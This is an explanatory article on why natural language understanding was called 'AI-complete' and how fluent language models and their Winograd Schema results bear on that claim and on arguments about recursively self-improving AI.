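# Natural language understanding as an AI-complete problem, and what fluent language models did to the claim

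## The claim that language would come last

Natural language understanding is the part of artificial intelligence (AI) that tries to get computers to work out what text or speech means, well enough to answer it, translate it or act on it. It deals with languages people speak, such as English or Swahili, rather than programming languages. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1950s, and for much of that time many of them expected machines to master it last. They called it "AI-complete", meaning roughly that solving it fully would be as hard as building a machine with general intelligence. Many linguists also doubted whether statistical learning could acquire even the grammar of a language.

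Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from enormous amounts of text and write fluently on almost any subject. This fluency arrived before most of the other abilities that people expect of general AI. It means only that the text is grammatical and relevant, and doesn't show whether the program understands anything. Programmers have known since the 1960s that a program can write fluently with little understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Linguistics* (2014) describes how ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's mock psychotherapist from that decade, matched the user's input against stored patterns and replied with a template that included some of the user's own words.

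The order in which AI capabilities arrive matters to a larger dispute about whether AI could ever build better AI. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks. A chess program is not AGI because it can only play chess. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI designs and builds more capable successors, which do the same in turn. Such a system would have to keep getting better at making improvements. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) distinguishes this from ordinary self-improvement, giving the example of a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Applied to its own code, the program might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds.

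An intelligence explosion is the rapid, compounding growth in ability that such a process might produce. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he imagined a machine that could far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good thought this would "unquestionably" follow, but his argument needs a further assumption. The philosopher David Chalmers, whose version of the argument Yampolskiy reports, states explicitly that a gain in intelligence must bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next machine. If the difficulty of each new design increases by more than the designer's ability, the process peters out, as the self-optimizing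 program did.

### How a language model learns

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. It does this with an artificial neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights start out random, so the predictions are useless at first. The training program feeds in a stretch of text from a book or a web page, and the model gives a probability for every token that might come next. Suppose the text so far is "The cashier opened the", and the model gives "register" a probability of one in eight. If the next word is "register", the program scores the error as −log₂(1/8), or 3 bits. A probability of one in two would have given an error of 1 bit. The program then uses calculus to work out which way to adjust each weight to make the error slightly smaller, adjusts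 them all, and moves on. For a large model, it repeats this through trillions of tokens. Nobody has to write down a rule of grammar or a fact about shops, because the text itself provides the right answer for each prediction.

After this first stage, the model is good at continuing text but unreliable at doing what anyone asks. Given a question, it may add another question. Developers therefore train it further, first on instructions paired with good replies and then with rewards. The model produces several answers, human raters or an automatic check (such as whether code passes its tests) score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

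### The sceptical argument

The view that language comes last can serve as a premise in an argument against self-improving AI:

1. An AI that improves itself must be able to do AI research.
2. AI research takes general intelligence.
3. Understanding language takes the same general intelligence.
4. Machines cannot get language from data, or will get it only after everything else.
5. So self-improving AI is impossible, or very remote.

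This is a reconstruction. Few authors state the whole chain, and some of those who supplied its parts would have rejected the conclusion.

Premise 1 is close to a definition. Good's *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines* (1951), published fourteen years before his paper on ultraintelligence, put the threshold between machines inferior and superior to people at the point where a machine "could do its own programming". In theory, a computer could get around the premise with no insight into AI by going through every possible program up to some length and keeping whichever one it could prove to be an improvement. Yampolskiy mentions this method and rightly dismisses it, because no feasible computer could finish the search.

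The claim that AI research requires general intelligence is more open to question. Yampolskiy calls creating recursively self-improving software an AI-complete problem because it amounts to writing a program that can write other programs. But he only speculates that the minimum intelligence needed to start the process is about human level, and he adds that a lower level cannot be ruled out. If a system with large gaps in its abilities could still do useful AI research, then showing that machines lack general intelligence would not show that they cannot improve themselves.

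The usual argument for premise 3 is that understanding even a simple text requires broad knowledge and the ability to reason with it. The computer scientist Lenhart Schubert made this case with a story in his University of Rochester lecture notes, *Meaning, Significance and Methods of Natural Language Processing (NLP)* (2019). Jeff is having dinner at Mario's and asking the waiter for the dessert menu when a masked man with a handgun runs in and demands the contents of the register. To follow this, a reader has to work out that Mario's is probably a restaurant and that the waiter works there. The reader also has to know that robbers wear masks to avoid being identified, that people tend to obey gunmen because they fear being shot, and that a "register" in a restaurant holds money, whereas in a computer it holds something else. None of this is in the story. Schubert concluded that anyone who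 solves language understanding will "have also solved the problem of thinking".

That conclusion makes thinking necessary for language, but the sceptic also needs language to be necessary for thinking. Otherwise a machine with no English might do excellent AI research in some formal notation of its own. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue for this second claim in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, on the grounds that a general intelligence of any practical use would have to understand people. A robot hauling waste must heed a shouted warning, and a machine that processes insurance claims must grasp exactly what the documents mean. This shows that such a machine would be much less useful without language, but doesn't show that it would be unable to think. Good, more interestingly, wanted the ultraintelligent machine to handle ordinary language with ease so that its instructor could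 teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He also thought it very possible that natural language, or something like it, was an essential ingredient of scientific imagination.

Landgrebe and Smith also come closest to stating the second half of the chain. They argue that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one. Since dialogue is necessary for AGI, they conclude that AGI is impossible. Their argument doesn't mention self-improvement, but anyone who accepts premise 2 needs only a short step to get from "no AGI" to "no self-improving AI".

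Good, by contrast, accepted premise 1 and wanted the machine to use language, but did not see language as a great barrier. He thought a detailed theory of meaning might be unnecessary because an artificial neural network with well-chosen parameters would largely handle meaning by learning from experience, somewhat as a child does. His guess was better than most later ones, although he had in mind a network with senses and limbs of some kind, which the first chatbots lacked.

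### Why machines were not supposed to get language

The plainest statement that language would come last is in Schubert's notes from August 2019. He wrote that computers did not genuinely understand ordinary language or converse naturally about arbitrary topics, and called this "the last, great barrier separating us from our machines." He was optimistic about breaking the barrier down, which he saw as the goal of the field, and looked forward to conversational machines that would help with housework and medical care. After the program AlphaGo succeeded at the board game Go, MIT Technology Review also singled out language as the fundamental capability that remained elusive. The abstract of a NeurIPS talk, *Why language understanding is not a solved problem*, suggested more cautiously that language might be among the parts of intelligence "that will be the hardest to solve".

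Premise 4, that machines cannot get language from data or will get it last, rests on two different worries. AI researchers worried mainly about knowledge of the world. They had built programs that handled English well, but only within a tiny domain. Around 1970 Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange simulated blocks on a table, and LUNAR answered questions about a database of moon rocks. Extending such programs to everything else people talk about meant giving them all the unstated facts that Jeff's story depends on. Researchers called this difficulty the "knowledge acquisition bottleneck", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schubert estimated that the programs would probably need hundreds of millions of items of knowledge.

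From the late 1980s the field turned to statistical methods, partly in the hope of getting past the bottleneck. Many researchers in the 1990s were surprised that statistics alone could produce usable translations. They had also long assumed that summarizing a text would require genuine understanding, until fairly crude methods did it tolerably well. These results should perhaps have made people less confident about which tasks need understanding. Schubert describes both results in the same notes, but he still thought conversation was beyond such methods. He considered chatbots trained on billions of online chats to be modern ELIZAs, and thought neural networks would not acquire language "without deliberate design based on a deep understanding" of how language and thought work.

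Landgrebe and Smith went beyond the worry about knowledge and argued that machines could not learn dialogue at all, because it varies as much as human culture does and no collection of examples could be large enough. They added that speakers leave much of what they mean unsaid, so the words alone are often not enough to interpret them correctly. For example, "After Paris we need to get to Abbeville before nightfall" is about northern France, and perhaps the closing times of war memorials, when one British tourist says it to another. Between two truck drivers from Oklahoma, it is about the traffic between Paris, Texas, and Abbeville, Louisiana. They also objected that what comes next in a dialogue depends on more than the state immediately before it, which puts dialogue beyond the simplest statistical models. That is true, but language models predict from thousands of earlier tokens at once,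 so it is a minor obstacle compared with the unspoken knowledge.

Linguists doubted that a machine could learn grammar, however much it knew about the world. In "Which car did Jack urge you to buy?", "which car" is the object of "buy", though the two are at opposite ends of the sentence. English speakers connect them without effort, although hardly anyone ever explained to them how. Noam Chomsky and many later linguists argued that children hear too little evidence to learn such things without inborn linguistic knowledge, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. By that reasoning, a statistical learner that started with no grammar had little hope of learning it from examples alone. Chomsky remained skeptical after chatbots appeared. In a March 2023 essay that Fortune (2023) reported, he and two co-authors maintained that such systems "differ profoundly from how humans reason and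 use language". That may well be true, but a machine can still learn grammar even if it works very differently from a child.

Either worry could be right without the other. A program might write faultless sentences without knowing why a masked man wants the money in the register, or it might know a good deal about robberies but describe them in broken English. A sceptic who concedes the grammar therefore gives up less than it might seem. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, grant that language models get syntax mostly right but maintain as firmly as before that AGI is impossible.

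### The order in which things happened

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over three years after Schubert's lecture notes. It conversed in good English about arbitrary topics, and other companies soon had chatbots that did the same. Fluency, which was supposed to come last, had arrived years before the skills that would matter for self-improvement. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, the chatbots of 2023 to 2025 helped its engineers with little more than short snippets of code, which people copied into their files by hand. Programs that could write and edit whole files on their own came only in 2025 and 2026. In March 2024 the company's model Claude Opus 3, which conversed fluently, could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours, and AI was doing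 a growing share of the work of developing new models. But Anthropic still wrote "We are not there yet" about a system that could design and build its own successor unaided.

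## What it means to call a problem AI-complete

Researchers who called language understanding AI-complete borrowed "complete" from the theory of computation, where it has an exact meaning. "AI-complete" began as laboratory slang, and several people have since tried to define it exactly, with mixed results. Whether a machine that understands language must also have general intelligence depends heavily on what counts as understanding language.

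### From slang to encyclopedia

The computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined the term "AI-complete" in the 1980s. Mallery (1988) credited her in a footnote in *Thinking About Foreign Policy* and thanked her for conversations that informed his work, so he probably learned the term from her directly. He explained that, by analogy with NP-completeness, an AI-complete problem is as difficult as the central problem of AI, "making computers as intelligent as people".

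Mallery and Gavan Duffy had built RELATUS, a program that turned English text into a network representing its meaning. With colleagues, they used it to study players' written accounts of prisoner's dilemma games, in which two people repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. RELATUS processed more than a hundred pages, but it needed literal, explicit English, so people had to rewrite the players' prose first. Mallery considered understanding unrestricted text AI-complete and thought a full solution might be a long way off.

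Erik Mueller had already used the term in his 1987 dissertation, *Daydreaming and Computation*. *Towards a computational theory of human daydreaming* (Mueller and Dyer, 1985) had earlier described his program DAYDREAMER, which made up imaginary scenarios from a memory of past experiences. Mueller called daydreaming one more AI-complete problem, on the grounds that solving any one AI problem would solve all the others. This claim is bolder than Mallery's, and it implies that a very good daydreaming program could be turned into a translator.

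The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, added an entry for "AI-complete" in 1991, which Yampolskiy reprints in *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012). The entry calls AI-complete problems "just too hard" and gives two examples. The Vision Problem is to build a system that sees as well as a person does, and the Natural Language Problem is to build one that understands and speaks a language as well as a person does. Both looked like self-contained engineering problems, but every attempt to solve them by then had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seemed to need.

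A year later Stuart Shapiro's article in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence* listed language understanding, vision, problem solving, and the representation of knowledge as AI-complete, which covers most of the field. His argument for language was that it requires broad knowledge, as Schubert later argued too. But broad knowledge isn't enough to make a complete language system a complete intelligent system, since it might still plan or calculate badly. He was more careful about vision, saying that general intelligence may be necessary if "interpreting" an image is taken broadly enough, a proviso that also applies to language.

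Most people still use the term loosely. According to LessWrong, a web forum that often discusses AI, they usually mean only that a problem is very hard.

### What NP-complete means

Suppose a university has 300 courses and wants to know whether it can fit all the exams into 20 slots so that no student has two at once. A program can quickly check a proposed timetable by looking for clashes among the 44,850 pairs of courses. Finding a timetable is much harder, because there are 20³⁰⁰ ways to assign the slots. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, whereas 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

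A reduction is a method that turns any solver of one problem into a solver of another. Exam timetabling is NP-complete because it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time. A fast method for timetabling would therefore yield one for deciding whether a set of parcels can fill a lorry exactly, and for thousands of other problems unrelated to exams. In 1972 Richard Karp showed that 21 well-known problems were NP-complete. When Montalvo borrowed the idea, computer scientists believed that no fast method existed for any of them.

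The slang term "AI-complete" kept that sense of hopelessness but left out the reductions, which make NP-completeness more than a complaint about difficulty. Nobody had shown, for example, how to turn a vision system into a translator. The class of AI problems also lacked the precise definition that NP has.

### Definitions with a person inside

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to supply the missing mathematics with a version of the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, that can ask a person for help. According to a University of Illinois page on Amir's project, he was motivated by the view that researchers had solved pieces of AI problems in isolation and so failed to address the computational core that the problems share.

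Shahaf and Amir measure a problem by a pair of quantities, ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩, where Φ_H is the human's share of the work and Φ_M is the machine's. Both depend on the size of the input, n. Reading printed text has complexity ⟨O(1), poly(n)⟩, meaning that the human's share stays below some fixed amount however long the text is, while the machine's share grows polynomially. In a conversation of n sentences, the person has to supply every reply, so the human's share grows in proportion to n. The machine only passes messages along. If the person forgets everything between replies, the machine must resend the whole conversation each time, for a total of 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2 sentences, so its share grows as n². A better program moves work from the human to the machine, so the scheme offers a common measure of progress for quite different problems.

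The person enters the mathematics as an oracle, a box that answers certain questions without anyone having to explain how. Yampolskiy gives the basic definition as

H ⊆ {Lᵢ | Lᵢ ⊆ Σ∗}.

Here Σ∗ is the set of all finite strings of symbols. Each Lᵢ is a set of strings for which the right answer is "yes", such as all spam emails, and H is the collection of such sets that a person can recognize. This version assumes that the person answers instantly and never makes a mistake. Shahaf and Amir also define more realistic versions, which attach to each Lᵢ the time the person needs, the probability of a correct answer, or a reward, since people do better when paid.

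Yampolskiy's own oracle, HumanBest, takes a string and returns a string, and can do anything that any human mind can do. An AI problem is any problem that the oracle can solve. Write HO for the set of all such problems, and A ≤ B to mean that a program able to consult a solver for B can solve A in polynomial time. His three definitions are then:

- C is **AI-complete** if C ∈ HO and X ≤ C for every X ∈ HO. People can solve C, and a solver for C would yield a solver for everything else that people can solve.
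- P is **AI-hard** if C ≤ P for some AI-complete C. A solver for P would yield all of that too, but P itself may be beyond people.
- X is **AI-easy** if X ≤ Y for some Y ∈ HO. A program with the right human help could solve X quickly.

The last name is misleading. Every AI-complete problem is also AI-easy, because it reduces to itself.

Yampolskiy first needed one problem he could show to be AI-complete, as Karp had needed an NP-complete one. He chose the Turing test, in which an examiner exchanges typed messages with a hidden party and tries to tell whether it is a person. People can pass as people, so the test is in HO. The other half of the definition concerns every problem that people can solve, with its input and output written as strings. The examiner can send the input as a question and expect the output as the answer, so every such problem is a possible part of the test. *Turing Test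 as a Defining Feature of AI-Completeness* (Yampolskiy, 2013) makes the same case.

He then extends the result by further reductions. A perfect question-answering system could take the test by treating each of the examiner's statements as a question, provided that it can handle questions that refer back to earlier ones. Yampolskiy thought IBM's quiz-playing program Watson could already more or less answer questions that don't refer back. A system that understands speech could answer written questions if another program read them aloud. The reduction doesn't work for chess, because a chessboard can't hold enough information to encode whatever an examiner might ask.

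Programming counts as AI-hard. Yampolskiy defines it as turning a description in ordinary language into working code that meets every requirement, including the unstated ones. Students asked for a tic-tac-toe program know without being told that it shouldn't take an hour over each move. A perfect programmer could pass the Turing test by writing, for each message, a program that replies as an average person would. But some programming assignments may be beyond any human, and in 2012 nobody knew how to write a program that passes the Turing test. If this reduction of the Turing test to programming is right, perfect programming cannot come much before perfect conversation.

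The argument about the Turing test has a gap, though. Most people asked to find the mistake in an algebraic topology proof would say they have no idea, so a program can say the same and still pass. The test therefore requires only the abilities of some plausible person, whereas HumanBest has the abilities of every specialist alive. Yampolskiy also defines a HumanAverage oracle, which fits the test better, but a machine that matched only the average person could not do AI research.

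### A worked reduction

The gap closes if the machine is more helpful than the test requires. Suppose someone has built a perfect conversation partner, a program that answers any typed message as well as the best-qualified person would and always tries to help. The task is to use it to build a proof checker that takes a proof with numbered steps and returns the number of the first faulty step, or 0 if there is none.

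1. The programmer writes the instructions once, in English: "Here is a proof with numbered steps. Reply with the number of the first step that does not follow, or 0 if they all do."
2. When a proof comes in, the checker puts the instructions in front of it and sends the whole message to the partner. This takes time proportional to the length of the proof.
3. The partner replies.
4. If the reply contains more than a number, the checker asks for the number alone.
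5. The checker outputs the number.

The checker is correct because the partner is, and it runs in polynomial time, not counting the partner's work. It is a few lines of code and contains no mathematics. With different instructions, it would find loopholes in contracts or suggest diagnoses from written case notes. Any problem that people can solve and that can be written as text reduces to perfect conversation in this way.

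Perfect conversation in text might provide the written part of general intelligence but leave out vision and movement. A photograph can be written out as several million numbers, but a person who read the list would not see a face in it. Yampolskiy avoids this problem by letting a computer display the data to the person inside the oracle. He forbids the computer to help in any other way, since the oracle would then have a computer's abilities as well as a human's. A partner that only exchanges messages has no such display. It could explain how to ride a bicycle, but the explanation wouldn't keep a robot upright. These gaps may matter little for AI research, since so much of that work consists of text and code.

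The partner also has to be nearly perfect. Suppose it can judge only one step of a 50-step proof at a time, and has a 95% chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, its chance of judging all 50 correctly is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance rises to about 60%. Someone who only wanted to chat would find both versions excellent. A program can therefore be good enough for nearly all the uses people have for conversation and still be a poor basis for solving all other problems.

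A related difficulty is that NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Exam timetabling is NP-complete even if ordinary software finds this year's timetable in a minute, because a solver has to work for every possible set of courses. Luis von Ahn and three colleagues used typical cases instead in a 2003 paper on CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. As Yampolskiy reports, they define an AI problem as a triple (S, D, f), where S is the set of instances, D is a probability distribution over them, and f gives the right answers. Some fraction of people must satisfy

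Pr[H(x) = f(x)] > δ

for an instance x drawn from D, which means that each of them answers correctly with a probability above δ. A program solves the problem if it succeeds with probability at least δ within a time limit τ. The problem is hard if no current program does this and AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. Yampolskiy observes that this settles difficulty by consensus.

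Typical cases suit conversation much better than worst cases do, because nobody expects a person to understand every possible sentence. But the reduction no longer works if the program only has to handle typical cases. Suppose one message in 10,000 is a request to find the mistake in a proof. A program could fail all of these and still answer 99.99% of messages well. A proof checker built on top of it would be useless, because it would send only requests of this kind.

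The most serious problem is the definition of the partner. In a typical NP-completeness proof, the ingenuity goes into the translation, which might turn a question about parcels into one about exams. The proof checker sends its question untranslated, because "answers any message as well as the best-qualified person would" already covers messages about proofs. On that definition, conversation is AI-complete almost by stipulation, and the reduction adds very little. If understanding language means only recovering what a text means, the reduction fails, because understanding a question is different from knowing its answer, even if the two abilities overlap a great deal in ordinary reading. Generations of mathematicians understood Fermat's Last Theorem, but proving it took more than 350 years.

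### Three claims under one label

Someone who calls language AI-complete may be making any of these claims:

- Solving language would give you AGI.
- AGI would give you language.
- Nobody will solve language before AGI exists.

Under Yampolskiy's definition, an AI-complete problem must be one that people can solve, and everything people can do must reduce to it. If understanding language is AI-complete, then solving it would produce AGI, and an AGI would be able to solve it. The definition doesn't cover timing, so the claim that nobody will solve language before AGI is a forecast that needs separate support.

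An AGI would be able to use language almost by definition, because AGI matches people on cognitive tasks and conversation is one of them. This doesn't rule out machines mastering language decades before AGI. An AGI would also be able to play chess, yet programs without general intelligence were beating world champions by the late 1990s. It is easy to mistake a sufficient condition for a necessary one, especially when the only creatures known to use language also had general intelligence.

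The forecast follows from the claim that solving language would give you AGI, as long as the conversion is quick. If a few lines of code could turn a perfect conversation partner into AGI, anyone who built the partner would soon have AGI too. But this argument applies only to a perfect partner and to abilities that fit into text, and it assumes that understanding language includes knowing the answers. It doesn't limit how early a machine could converse well on most subjects while getting some things badly wrong.

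The forecast could also be right even if no reduction exists. In an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one participant pointed out that people call two different classes of problem AI-complete: those that human programmers probably won't solve before they build superintelligence, and those whose solutions they could fairly easily repurpose to get human-level AI. The participant expected perfect machine translation to come no earlier than AGI, but doubted that anyone could turn a perfect translator into AGI. This seems right, because a machine could translate a physics paper flawlessly from Russian into English without being able to do the next experiment. Placing a problem in the first class means guessing what programmers will find difficult, and such guesses can be badly wrong. "Language is very hard and AI is very hard" was a reasonable basis for a guess, but it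 is much weaker evidence than a reduction.

Mallery accepted that a full solution to language required a full solution to AI. But he predicted a series of increasingly sophisticated language programs before AI was solved, each requiring people to do less rewriting of the text. He set no limit on how good these programs might become.

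## Sentences that need knowledge of the world

The formal definitions give little support to the claim that language is AI-complete. A more persuasive argument, illustrated by Schubert's restaurant robbery, is that readers rely on facts that aren't in the text. Even a short, ordinary sentence can require a fact about furniture or local politics. If the missing fact could be about anything, a program that reads as well as a person has to know roughly what a person knows.

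### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s. By the end of the decade he had lost patience with colleagues who thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was close. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, answered them with a story about a boy called Little John, who has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen."

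"Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and hardly any other language has one word for both, so a translator must choose. Readers choose the playpen without noticing, because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and that a toy box fits in a playpen but not in a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar of the time contained this information. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" could make the right choice, except by some arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example.

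Bar-Hillel's main target was an idea from the mathematician Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum had started much of the research. Weaver suggested that a machine could settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at the N words on either side of it, if N was large enough. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they also use what they already know. A machine could process the whole paragraph, or a whole book, and still lack any information about how big a toy box is. Nearby words can even lead to the wrong translation. A program that translates "pen" as the French *plume* whenever "inkstand" is close by will get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

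Colleagues usually asked Bar-Hillel why nobody could just give the machine the missing knowledge. He thought this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and the number of facts that people know is in a sense infinite. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on forever. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might one day do the same, which is hard to reconcile with his phrase "no imaginable program". He objected only that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw the right inferences in the right circumstances.

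He also wavered about how long the obstacle would last. In places he ruled out fully automatic high-quality translation only for the foreseeable future, but elsewhere in the same short text he wrote that a few percent of the work would stay out of reach despite every conceivable effort. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) predicted more bluntly that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators", even for scientific papers. Anthony Oettinger, who worked on translating Russian by computer at Harvard, agreed with the main outlines of the critique (Oettinger, 1963).

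Bar-Hillel accepted that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentences, but he thought that as long as they sometimes turned up, a person would have to check the machine's output. He also warned against judging progress by the share of ambiguity that a program removes. A Russian sentence of twenty words might have tens of thousands of possible combinations of English renderings. A program that settled all but four of the words, and left three options for each, would cut the number to 3⁴ = 81. It would seem to have done nearly all the work, but the remaining choices might take many times the effort of the earlier ones.

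### Blocks and councilmen

One way to avoid needing a universal encyclopedia was to limit a program to a small world. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT, matched many people's idea of a machine that understands English. Its world contained only a box, some coloured blocks and pyramids, and a robot arm to move them. When told to find a block taller than the one it was holding and put "it" into the box, SHRDLU worked out that "it" meant the taller block. It could explain why it had moved something earlier, and when a user defined a "steeple" as a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid, it could build one.

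SHRDLU could do this because Winograd could write down everything relevant. The program had the size, colour and position of every object, and rules about what can stand on what, so it could check a possible interpretation against the facts. This is close to what Bar-Hillel wanted a translator to do with the toy box. But outside that world SHRDLU faced the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It had no information about how big a playpen is, let alone why people apply for permits.

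The example for which Winograd is now better known comes from his 1972 thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A second version replaces "feared" with "advocated".

With "feared", "they" are the councilmen, and with "advocated" they are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both, so the difference must come from what readers know about councils, demonstrations and reasons for refusing things. Translators can't always leave the pronoun ambiguous. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a gardener who used the shovel more than the rake "because it was poorly made". In German, the shovel is *sie* and the rake is *er*, so a translator must decide which tool was poorly made before translating "it".

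### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed turning Winograd's example into a test. He wanted an improvement on the Turing test, which programs had done well on by dodging questions and distracting the judges. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in only a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The most famous is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large", with "small" replacing "large" in the second version. The examiner picks one of the two at random and asks what is too large, or too small.

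Using pairs removes most of the shortcuts to the answer. For instance, a program that always chooses the noun nearest to the pronoun will be right for one sentence of the pair and wrong for the other, so it will score 50% on average, the same as guessing. Any clue that stays the same when the special word changes is useless for the same reason.

Levesque also had to keep the special word from revealing the answer by itself. He excluded pairs such as "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" as the alternative word, because pills can't be pregnant and women can't be carcinogenic. He also excluded a sentence in which a racing car zooms past a school bus because it is going so "fast" or "slow". Racing cars and "fast" occur together so often that a program could match them by counting words, without knowing anything about overtaking. Word statistics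 were expected to fail on any schema that passed these checks, so that solving it would require knowledge of the world.

Such schemas were hard to write. Ernest Davis of New York University, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. He had to abandon one promising attempt, "Tom's books are full of mistakes. Some of them are quite [foolish/worthless]", because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The standard test set has only 273 sentences. This is still enough to tell a program that understands from one that guesses, since people in most studies got 90% to 96% of such sentences right.

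The only public contest took place in 2016, at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. In a qualifying round for the true schemas, six systems tried to resolve 60 pronouns that the organizers had taken mostly from existing books. The best system scored 58%. Most of the others contained hand-written knowledge that fitted the published examples, and they did no better than chance on new ones. At this point the challenge looked like the kind of barrier Bar-Hillel had described.

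Programs largely solved the Winograd Schema Challenge within about three years. In 2018 a rule-based program became the first to beat chance on all 273 sentences, scoring 57.1%. The language model GPT-2 reached 70.7% in 2019, and in May of that year Vid Kocijan got 72.5% by giving another model, BERT, extra training on pronouns. By November a third model, RoBERTa, had reached 90.1%. GPT-3's score of 88.3% in 2020 is perhaps more striking, because it had been trained only to predict text, with no training aimed at pronouns.

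### What the scores were worth

Several researchers had warned that something like this would happen. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told Davis by email that the challenge would produce clever brute-force tricks and no understanding. Others thought a smart graduate student could probably crack it. Davis and his fellow organizer Leora Morgenstern later reviewed the challenge's defeat with Kocijan and conceded that the critics had been right. Kocijan and colleagues argue that solving the schemas doesn't demonstrate commonsense reasoning, and that it was a mistake to think resolving the pronouns required it. They cite Yanai Elazar and colleagues, who blamed the apparent success on lax scoring, flaws in the sentences, and leakage from the training data. When Elazar's team corrected for these, existing models scored significantly lower.

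The schemas had been on the web for years, and language models train on web text, so the models may have memorized them. OpenAI searched GPT-3's training text for the schemas and found 132. But the model scored only 2.6% lower on the schemas the search didn't find than on the whole set, so memory can't account for much of its success. Another test uses schemas that had never been published, which a model couldn't have memorized. In 2018 systems built on BERT did no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. In June 2019 a model reached 89.0%, against 96.1% for people.

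Some of the schemas also broke Levesque's own rules. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found that word associations were enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences, or 13.6%. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker must get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees. Still, a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed at the rest would score only about 57%. RoBERTa scored 90.1%, or about 246 sentences, so it must have answered at least 209 of the other 236 correctly, or 89%. More complicated associations may have helped with some of these, but a complicated enough set of associations about what fits into what is hard to tell apart from knowing what fits into what.

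Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues built a larger and harder set, WinoGrande, to find out how much of the progress was real. They paid online workers to write about 44,000 sentences. They then trained simple classifiers on random samples, threw out sentences that more than three-quarters of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process until 12,282 were left. RoBERTa's score fell from 90.1% on the original schemas to 79.1% on WinoGrande, and GPT-3's from 88.3% to 77.7%. People scored 94%. The drop of about eleven points suggests that the old scores had overstated the models' ability, but both models were still far above chance. By 2021 the model T5 had reached 91.3% after training on WinoGrande and other tests of common sense.

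WinoGrande had faults too. In one sentence, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square", but the sentence has already said which were square. Kocijan and colleagues also found that 56% of the filtered sentences had lost their twins, which were the main protection against superficial clues. They saw the quick rise in WinoGrande scores as more evidence that models can learn a narrow task without learning common sense. In their view, a fact about containers should be just as useful for loading a lorry or following a film as for interpreting "it". At the time, models that chose the right noun often couldn't pick out the correct explanation for it.

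The reviewers were right that a good score on pronouns doesn't guarantee common sense in general, but that doesn't mean the models had no relevant knowledge. A program that picks the trophy when the word is "large" and the suitcase when it is "small", and does as well with potatoes, pillars and college fees, must contain something that functions like knowledge of those facts, even if it can't use them for much else. As a better test, the reviewers suggested asking a system free-form questions about a long document, or giving it a new task in words. Chatbots now handle both routinely, so the models the reviewers criticized in 2022 are a poor guide to current ones.

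### Translation today

Bar-Hillel's claim was about translation, and real documents are a fairer test of it than sentences designed to be difficult. The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a translation competition. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report on 60 systems and 30 language pairs. People evaluated the translations for about half of the pairs, including English into Czech, Icelandic, Korean, Egyptian Arabic and Maasai, and Japanese into Chinese. The organizers used whole documents, including news, social media threads and video transcripts, and for these three kinds they kept the texts that looked hardest.

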